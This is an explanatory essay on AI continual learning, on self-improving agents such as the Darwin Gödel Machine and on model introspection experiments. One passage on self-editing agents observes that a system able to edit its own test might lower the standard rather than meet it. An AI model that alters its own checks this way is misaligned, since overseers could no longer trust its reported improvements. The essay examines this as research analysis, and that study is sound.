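A note-taking agent writes down what might help later, and the harness stores it. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the store and puts the notes that seem relevant into the context window. People can read and correct these notes. The notes can also stay useful after the model is replaced, since *Learning on the Job* reports that memory built up with one model transferred to others.

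*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents can keep learning this way without any change to the weights. It also lists what this requires: the note has to survive, the agent has to access it and use it, and using it has to improve the result. Suppose an agent that handles invoices has noted that it should ask for an order number first. A clean-up program might delete the note, or a search for "billing" might miss it. The agent might also read the note and ignore it, or follow it with a customer who doesn't use order numbers.

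That last kind of failure can cancel out the benefit of taking notes. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction a code-repair agent learned on one family of tasks could hurt its work on others. When the agent retrieved only the instructions for the matching family, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 further paired runs, this arrangement beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that was never updated by 0.055, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

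The simplest way to avoid choosing what to save is to keep the whole record in the context window. But an agent that adds 20,000 tokens a day will fill a million-token window in 50 days, and then part of the record has to be discarded or summarized.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares full records with several kinds of notes. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database. The table names are obscure, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

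Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 7.8% with the notepad. With Mem0, a commercial memory system, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with the full record. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback had exposed them.

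These tasks suit a full record because they involve only tens of problems, far fewer than a year of work would. The models are also from the first half of 2026. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 sequences of five work assignments, where an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences when given feedback and a second try after each failure.

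It is hard to tell from those figures how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish about 24% of the sequences. Opus 5 may well have learned a good deal, since later assignments may be harder or depend on earlier ones. Running the same agent with its memory wiped before each assignment would help show how much it learned.

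### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on a new task changes weights that earlier tasks also depend on. For example, a tiny model could predict café bills with two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a cake. Both start at zero. The first task is to learn that a coffee and a cake together cost £6. Training raises both weights equally until each is 3.

The second task is to learn that a coffee alone costs £4. Training raises the coffee weight to 4 and leaves the cake weight at 3, because this example contains no cake. The model now gets the second bill right but predicts £7 for the first. It has forgotten the first task, although a coffee weight of 4 and a cake weight of 2 would get both bills right.

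Researchers observed this problem in neural networks in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, though it is now better known as catastrophic forgetting. The café model has enough weights for both tasks, but nothing in the second round of training corrects the errors it causes on the first task. One remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones, and it would lead the café model to the right prices. But a developer who wants to protect everything a language model has learned can't replay trillions of tokens every time the model learns something new.

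Another remedy is to resist changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation (2017). In the café example, both weights mattered equally for the first task, so this method would leave the coffee price between 3 and 4 and get both bills slightly wrong. A third approach is to add new weights for new skills.

People also forget, but usually more gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google has built a prototype, Hope, whose parts also update at different speeds. Google reported that Hope did better than a standard model on several language tests, but Goodhart said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

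In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by teaching a small model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. The test questions required more than repeating the fact. For example, the model had to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

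After training that repeated each fact in the same two formats, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% after training that used 24 varied examples for each fact. The original model got 91% right, under more lenient marking, when it had the relevant fact in its prompt.

The way the model learned a fact made little difference to whether it remembered that fact later. The training on later facts mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. Afterwards it answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact correctly if the later training was varied, but only 8% to 9% if that training was repetitive.

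Even when the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, its weights sometimes still held some of the information. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about something it had learned through repetition. In the median case, the statement of the fact still kept 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given it.

### SEAL

If varied examples help, a model might learn to write good ones for itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested this idea with a method they called SEAL. They compared it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. The main experiment works like this:

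1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
2. Software trains a copy of the model on this text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software repeats this with five self-edits for each passage and keeps the one that led to the best answers.
5. The original model trains on the winning self-edits, so that it learns to write more like them.

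Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with 50 passages each, using a model with 7 billion weights. They then tested it on 200 new passages, either teaching the model one passage at a time or all 200 together:

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
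| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding about repetition. SEAL helped a good deal, and its self-edits were at least as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But when the model learned all 200 passages together, 8.3 of the 11.1 points of improvement came from asking it to write implications, and the other 2.8 came from its learning to write better ones.

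Even the best score, 47.0%, is low for this task. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages partly because the model could fully understand them when they were in its context window. A harness that saved and retrieved the right passage would probably do much better than SEAL.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, including which altered copies of the examples to use and what learning rate to set. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. However, the test had only eight puzzles, selected because they could be solved with a good hand-made setting.

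Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of passages and updated its weights after each one. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined with more updates, but did not collapse completely. They had not trained SEAL to avoid this. A reward that also counted answers to questions about earlier passages might help, but it would make an already slow method slower. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and one round of training required 750 trial updates and about six hours on two high-end processors.

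SEAL determines how it studies, but people supplied the passages it studied and the questions used to judge whether it had succeeded. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but that SEAL restricts it to training data and a few settings.

### Notes and weights on the same tasks

Until recently, hardly anyone had directly compared notes with weight updates. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) made this comparison using puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. A learner loses one point for each example of the rule it requests, one for each wrong answer, and 16 for failing a puzzle. A learner that requests two examples and makes one mistake before solving the puzzle therefore loses three points.

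Each of 25 kinds of puzzle comes back eight times, always with a new grid, so remembering the rule helps but remembering an old answer doesn't. At the end, the learner faces 100 more puzzles of these kinds and 100 of kinds it has never met. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Each figure is the share of points the learner saved compared with a version whose memory was wiped before every puzzle.

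| What the learner kept | Saved on familiar kinds | Saved on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | None measurable | None measurable |
| Every example it had bought | 37% | None measurable |
| A tested program for each kind of puzzle | 65% | None measurable |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert instructions for both models | 34% | None measurable |
| Weights trained to imitate the stronger model | 57% | 29% |

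Some of the failures of notes were due to poor software. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but its harness displayed only six notes at a time, selected without information about which puzzle was coming. The model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, test and save a program for each kind of puzzle, it saved 74% on familiar puzzles. Notes can work well, but these models needed instructions to take useful ones.

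On new kinds of puzzle, none of the methods based on notes helped measurably, even with the newer GPT-6 Luna, whereas training the weights did. All the puzzles use the same basic operations, so good notes about those operations could have helped. Training seems to have improved general skill at the puzzles in a way that keeping notes did not.

Two things limit what this result shows. First, the untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness but 31 without it, so part of what it learned in training was how to operate the harness. It solved about 50 after training, more than the 31 it had solved without the harness, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too. Second, it learned by imitating a stronger model, and an agent at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and a method in which the model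 learns from its own output, but neither worked.

### Whether this is the real gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known case for treating this as the main obstacle to AGI. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, and he concluded that it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models.

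He is essentially complaining about an employee who never improves on the job. A brilliant new employee may be worth more on the first day than an experienced one. But within six months, most people learn which shortcuts are safe and what their manager dislikes. An employee who learned none of this would be exasperating, however brilliant, and the manager would have to keep adding to a list of instructions.

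Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories, but this supports Patel less than it seems to. Their tests include recalling a short sequence after a delay, remembering the gist of a story and following a user's preferences over time. An agent with a notes file could do much of this if the tester counted the file as part of the system. Patel's employee could pass all of these tests without ever getting better at the work.

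Patel later added a dilemma, which *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces. Companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel. Patel argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is doubtful. The training would make sense even if on-the-job learning worked perfectly, because teaching a model Excel once and giving the skill to every copy is cheaper than having each copy learn it at work.

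Others think the problem will be easier to solve. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was less difficult than it seemed. It also reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The benchmarks from October and November 2026 don't suggest that this has happened, although a company could have unpublished methods. Patel predicted that laboratories would make real progress and release something they called continual learning. But according to the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

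A more direct reply to Patel is that an employer cares about the work, not where the learning is stored. A long context can hold a project's recent history, notes can record the manager's preferences, and the developer can train general lessons into the next model. People also rely on files and calendars, so it would be unfair to count only what an AI system stores in its weights.

This reply is strong for particular facts, which a note can usually preserve better than a weight update can, but weaker for skills. Lenton and colleagues' notes did not help with unfamiliar puzzles, and retraining is slow and mixes lessons from many workplaces. If one customer wants blunt reports and another wants tactful ones, training on both won't make the model right for either. Retraining also depends on people. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper in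 which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik object that engineers have to collect the data and rebuild the model when it fails somewhere new. They propose a separate controller that would decide when the system should learn by watching and when by acting.

A good test would give the same model the same job for several months in four versions: one that starts fresh every day, one with notes, one with the longest possible record, and one with regular weight updates. All four would get the same feedback and no help from a stronger model. The examiners would test each version on familiar tasks, on related new ones, and on what it could do at the start, to check for forgetting. They would also count the hours people spent tidying notes or preparing training data, because a system that needs constant help isn't learning the job by itself.

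New human employees should do the same job, since nobody can tell whether a 25% gain is poor without knowing what a person would achieve. If the version with notes kept improving on new tasks about as fast as the people did, Patel's objection would be much weaker. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the people kept improving, he would be right that something important is missing. The version with weight updates would then show whether training could supply what is missing.

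## Programs that read and rewrite their own code

When a model stops improving, engineers retrain it with software that the model could in principle read and change. A system that rewrote this software well might repair how it learns. Critics who say AI cannot read its own source code usually mean it cannot do anything like this.

### What counts as source code

The harness, the training code and the weights of an agent could each count as its source code, but they differ in who controls them and in what an edit changes:

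| Layer | What it contains | Who normally controls it | What an edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, tools, memory files and the loop that calls the model | Whoever runs the agent | How the same model works from then on |
| Training and serving code | The rules for adjusting the weights, and the software that runs the finished model on chips | The developer | Training code affects only models trained later; serving code affects how the present one runs |
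| Weights | Billions of learned numbers | The developer, unless it publishes them | The model itself |

A model may fail to explain its training code because it cannot understand the code, or because nobody gave it the files. Only the first reason reflects a lack of ability. Developers have good reasons to restrict access, since competitors could copy their training methods and anyone who stole the weights could run the model. If a public chatbot cannot quote its training code, that is mostly because of the company's security.

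A fair test would plant a fault in the files for an isolated copy of an agent and ask the agent to find it. Current models would probably do well at finding faults in the harness and the training code, which are ordinary software of a kind they already write. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired broken computing environments without help. A fault in the weights would be harder to find. Even if each weight took only one token, a model with 7 billion weights would need 7,000 context windows of a million tokens to read them all, and reading them would not show what they do.

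### A program that prints itself

Reading one's own code, in the sense of having the text available, is easy. This Python program prints itself exactly:

```python
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The `print` command fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and turns `%%` into a single `%`. The output is the same 41 characters as the program. Programmers call such a program a quine and consider it cheating if the program opens its own file.

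Quines are a special case of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) states it informally: "A program can have access to its own description". More precisely, for any procedure a computer can carry out on a program's text and some data, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own text and whatever data you give it. For example, if the procedure counts the characters in the text, the program prints its own length.

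So it is logically possible for a program to read its own code. But the 41-character program doesn't understand what it prints, and a program with full access to its own code may still be unable to predict what that code will do. Keller uses the recursion theorem to prove a limit of this kind. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program would accept any given input. You could then write a program N that obtains its own code, uses H to predict whether N will accept the input, and does the opposite. H would be wrong about N, so H cannot exist.

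Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no procedure can correctly decide, for every rewrite of every program, whether the new version behaves better. It can still be possible to judge a particular rewrite. For instance, programmers can often prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one.

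### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would make only changes it had proved to be improvements. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows of its environment, and its goal, which is a utility function such as expected future reward.
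2. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs. These can read the machine's own code and propose a replacement for it.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the replacement now has higher utility than keeping the present code.
4. If it finds one in time, the machine runs the replacement, which can rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

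The machine's initial software must contain a description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this apparent circularity is not a fundamental problem, because software can include a program that prints the software.

The comparison in step 3 is strict because keeping the present code includes continuing to search, and so includes any better replacement the searcher would find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 points if it never changed, and a replacement would earn 110. If another hour of searching would turn up a replacement worth 130, then keeping the present code is worth nearly 130, and the machine cannot prove that it should switch to the one worth 110 (assuming its axioms are true). Schmidhuber therefore calls every change the machine makes "globally optimal". Each change is the best choice only given the machine's goal, its axioms and the way it searches, and a much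 better program may exist that the machine would never find.

The search is also very slow. In the initial design, each proof-generating program gets a share of the time that falls by a constant factor with each extra instruction. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If that program generates the needed proof, the search takes about 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as running the program alone. Schmidhuber hoped the machine would find and prove improvements to the search itself, but it would have to use the original search to find the first one.

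A machine cannot directly observe all of its own state, because reading a value that changes at every step, such as the pointer to the current instruction, changes that value. It can sometimes deduce such values from its code instead, but not always.

A more basic problem is that nobody can write the axioms for a working AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that might benefit from another tool, such as one for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the language model was trained and on the tasks it will be given, and a tool that helps in one setting may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool would help, the machine would need an exact theory of how the model behaves.

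### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with perfect axioms about the world and unlimited computing power, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may have to ignore some useful changes to its code, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that it may be unable to prove they are useful. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. But people adopt most of their improvements after trying them, without proving anything.

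Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what a logical system can prove about its own reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a system that can express enough arithmetic can prove "if A is provable in this system, then A is true" only for statements A that it can already prove.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes, compares the proof to a joke argument for the existence of Santa Claus. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". The argument runs as follows:

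1. Assume that the system can prove "if A is provable, then A".
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and putting this together with S gives a proof of A. So if S is provable, A is provable too.
3. By the assumption in step 1, it follows that if S is provable, then A.
4. That is what S states, and the system can carry out all this reasoning, so it has proved S.
5. Since S is provable, and the system can prove that it is, the system can also prove A.

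Applying Löb's theorem to the statement 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a system proves its own consistency, it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable. It can then trivially prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, 0 = 1 is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for a machine designed to build a better version of itself. Suppose the new version will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe, using the same axioms as the old version. Before switching, the old version tries to prove that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. Under the theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe itself. But the new version is meant to be cleverer and to find proofs the old version can't anticipate.

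The old version could avoid the problem by having stronger axioms than its successor, including an axiom that the successor's axioms prove only true statements. The successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker set. A machine that started with ten extra axioms of this kind could approve only ten generations. Changes that save time without altering any result are easier to justify, because the machine can compare the old and new code directly.

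These limits apply to machines that require proof. They are a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to guarantee that a self-modifying system will stay safe, but they don't prevent a system from improving itself by trial and error.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Turing had already answered the objection that Gödel's work limits machines but not people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a version of it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's version in 1989. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas began with a machine that produces theorems of arithmetic. Its operations correspond to a formal system with a Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the sentence is not provable in that system. If the system is consistent, the machine can't prove the sentence. Lucas argued that a person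 can see that the sentence is true, so the person's mind is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because that creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

The standard reply is that Gödel proved only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A reasonably strong machine can prove this conditional too. The person is ahead of the machine only if they also know that the system is consistent. But if the person's own reasoning corresponds to that system, the second incompleteness theorem prevents them from proving its consistency by that reasoning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before the paper came out.

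Lucas answered that people are basically consistent because they correct contradictions when they notice them, while an inconsistent machine could prove any statements and would assert them without correcting them. However, people may hold contradictory beliefs that nobody ever compares, and fixing the errors we notice does not prove that none remain.

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that people are consistent. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the system corresponding to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to write down its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which Lucas can't assert without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. People therefore seem to have the same kind of limitation that Lucas found in machines.

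Penrose offered a new version of the argument in 1994, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* summarizes. Suppose a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system that adds to F the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true, although that system can't prove it. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, objects that this argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth itself. Such a notion leads to contradictions when applied to sentences like "this sentence is false". The usual ways of restricting it either break Penrose's reasoning or require further assumptions.

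The argument would be hard to apply to current systems even if it worked. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, so their output is not a list of theorems from a consistent system. Like people, they don't assert everything that follows from a contradiction.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues dropped the demand for proof and tested each change instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own harness. It began with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. One cycle works like this:

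1. The software picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

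Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python software, and Polyglot sets shorter tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, make more precise edits, attempt a task several times, and have another model choose the best attempt.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
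|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved there, so its new features were useful beyond the benchmark used to select them. They also helped models that were not used in the search. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to SWE-bench. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when you choose the best of many noisy results, so a self-improving system needs to be tested on tasks that were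 not used to select it.

Two comparisons show what the design contributed. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified themselves. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. With the archive, two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

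This is good evidence that an AI system can read its own harness, find weaknesses in it and fix some of them. It resembles what Turing expected of machines that revise their programs after observing the results of their own behaviour. But the starting agent was so basic that there were many ways to improve it, and the best resulting agent only matched an open-source agent that people had designed and scored below the best commercial systems. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

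The system also left most of itself unchanged. Its language models were frozen, so every gain came from using the same weights better. It could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training scripts and produce new models, but they did not try this because of the computing it would need.

Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself. That is plausible when self-improvement means editing Python files, but less plausible when it means deciding which training data to collect or whether a new model is safe to use. Changes that raise a benchmark score might also introduce a security flaw. They therefore ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes, and they reported no harmful behaviour.

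Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 35%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants average 45%. A search based only on agents' own scores would rank A higher, but B is the better agent to build on. The clade-based measure avoids the doubtful assumption that a good coder is a good self-improver by taking into account how each agent's descendants perform.

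Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its own tools while working on a task, rather than in a separate search beforehand. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and calls such systems "fully open-ended". That description seems too strong, because such a system still needs some way to tell whether an edit helped. If people supply the test, they still decide what counts as an improvement. If the system can edit the test too, lowering the standard may be easier than meeting it.

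### AI work on the next models

Inside AI companies, models already work on the code that produces their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise that work.

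Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. The share of merged code is also a poor measure of how much the code achieves, because AI systems can produce many lines that add little, like the duplicated statements in Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 26% is more relevant to self-directed improvement, because leading research takes more judgement than writing code to someone else's plan, but it depends more on how the raters understood "leads".

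Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is compatible with the 80% figure. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project and an AI system does it instantly, the project still takes 60% as long, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers spend the remaining time choosing what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. Any time people spend checking the AI's code reduces the gain.

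This is also a different kind of self-improvement from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. When Claude edits a training script, the edit affects a later model, not the Claude that made it, and only after people have decided to train that model, paid for the computing and judged it good enough to use. Engineers and models improve the next system together, and the published figures don't show how well the models would do alone.

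### Whether an AGI must be able to rewrite itself

People sometimes argue that a system that can't rewrite its own code is not AGI, because a true AGI would be able to transform itself as well as the world. The usual reply is that this assumes its conclusion. Defining "true AGI" as a system that can rewrite itself gives no reason to think that general intelligence requires this ability, and people are generally intelligent even though they cannot rewire their own brains.

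A better argument starts from a definition of AGI that doesn't mention self-rewriting. If an AGI can do the range of intellectual work that humans can, it could write harnesses and training code, since some humans do. It could presumably also work on the code it runs on, if someone gave it the files.

This argument is sound, but it requires an AGI to do only what human engineers can do. Engineers can't read a model's weights like a program, so an AGI would not have to either. Many of the changes engineers make don't improve a model, so the argument doesn't show that an AGI would improve itself rapidly or endlessly. It also applies only to definitions of AGI that cover the whole range of human expertise, since a typical adult can't program.

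Requiring an AGI to rewrite its own code also makes the result depend on what the system is permitted to do. Suppose a company has two identical systems and lets only one edit its harness. It would be strange to call that one AGI but not the other, when they differ only in a file permission. The requirement should at most be that a system could improve its code if allowed to.

Supporters of the requirement sometimes answer that people do transform themselves, through writing, schooling and even coffee. These have changed what people can think and do. But if they count as self-transformation, so do the notes and tools that current agents already write for themselves, and the requirement would no longer separate today's AI from AGI.

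## What models can report about their own workings

A reader can learn little from a file of weights because each weight sets only how strongly one unit in the network affects another, and its effect on an answer depends on the other weights. Many different files can also describe the same network. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the file but none of the network's answers. A layer of only ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders.

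When people ask whether a system knows itself, they usually care less about its fixed structure than about what is happening inside it, such as what it is considering, whether it is guessing, and why it chose an answer. In a language model, this information is in the activations, the numbers the network computes for each piece of text. Introspection, in which a model reports on its own internal state, is therefore closer to human self-knowledge than reading a file of weights is.

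### What counts as introspection

A true statement about oneself is not enough. A chatbot can correctly state that it is a language model because its training taught it to, without examining anything. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, set out four requirements in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report.
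3. That dependence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bridges can reread its answers and infer that it is preoccupied with bridges, but so can anyone else.
4. The model registers the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word. The answer is accurate, but the model may simply have followed the inclination.

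Lindsey did not claim to have shown the fourth directly. He also favoured a definition that requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could apply without using more computing. In practice, then, a report counts as introspection only if it meets that standard and depends on the model's internal state.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such an advantage in models that are now old. They asked a model questions about an answer it had not yet written, such as what the second character would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

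Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompts that the training had not included:

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
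|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour without teaching it anything about its new answers to the test questions. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

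The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared on harder questions. They could not predict the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, at 76.5%.

A model may also predict itself better than another model does simply because the two models are different. Llama has to imitate a different model to predict GPT-4o, but it can predict itself by responding as it normally would. The fairest comparison would be with a nearly identical model, so Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting weights.

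Song and colleagues tested a model on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They measured the model's preference directly as log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence), where *P* is the probability the model gives to the sentence. If the first sentence is eight times as probable as the second, the difference is about 2.1. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow those of a very similar model.

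The models answered the grammar questions fairly accurately, but the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict. A simpler experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. These models had no training in self-prediction, and a larger commercial model might do better. Still, the finding weakens Binder and colleagues' case. Similarity could also explain why the retrained GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour, since a retrained model is more similar to its current version than to its earlier one.

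Lindsey prefers to call Binder and colleagues' finding self-modelling, because it concerns what a model would do and not what is happening inside it now. He cites related work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The model could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, it can't have copied them from something people wrote about AI. However, an outsider who studied the choices used in training could work out the same weights.

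### Planting a concept

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this with Claude models. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

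When a pattern was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models did not falsely report one. In one case the pattern came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the answer away.

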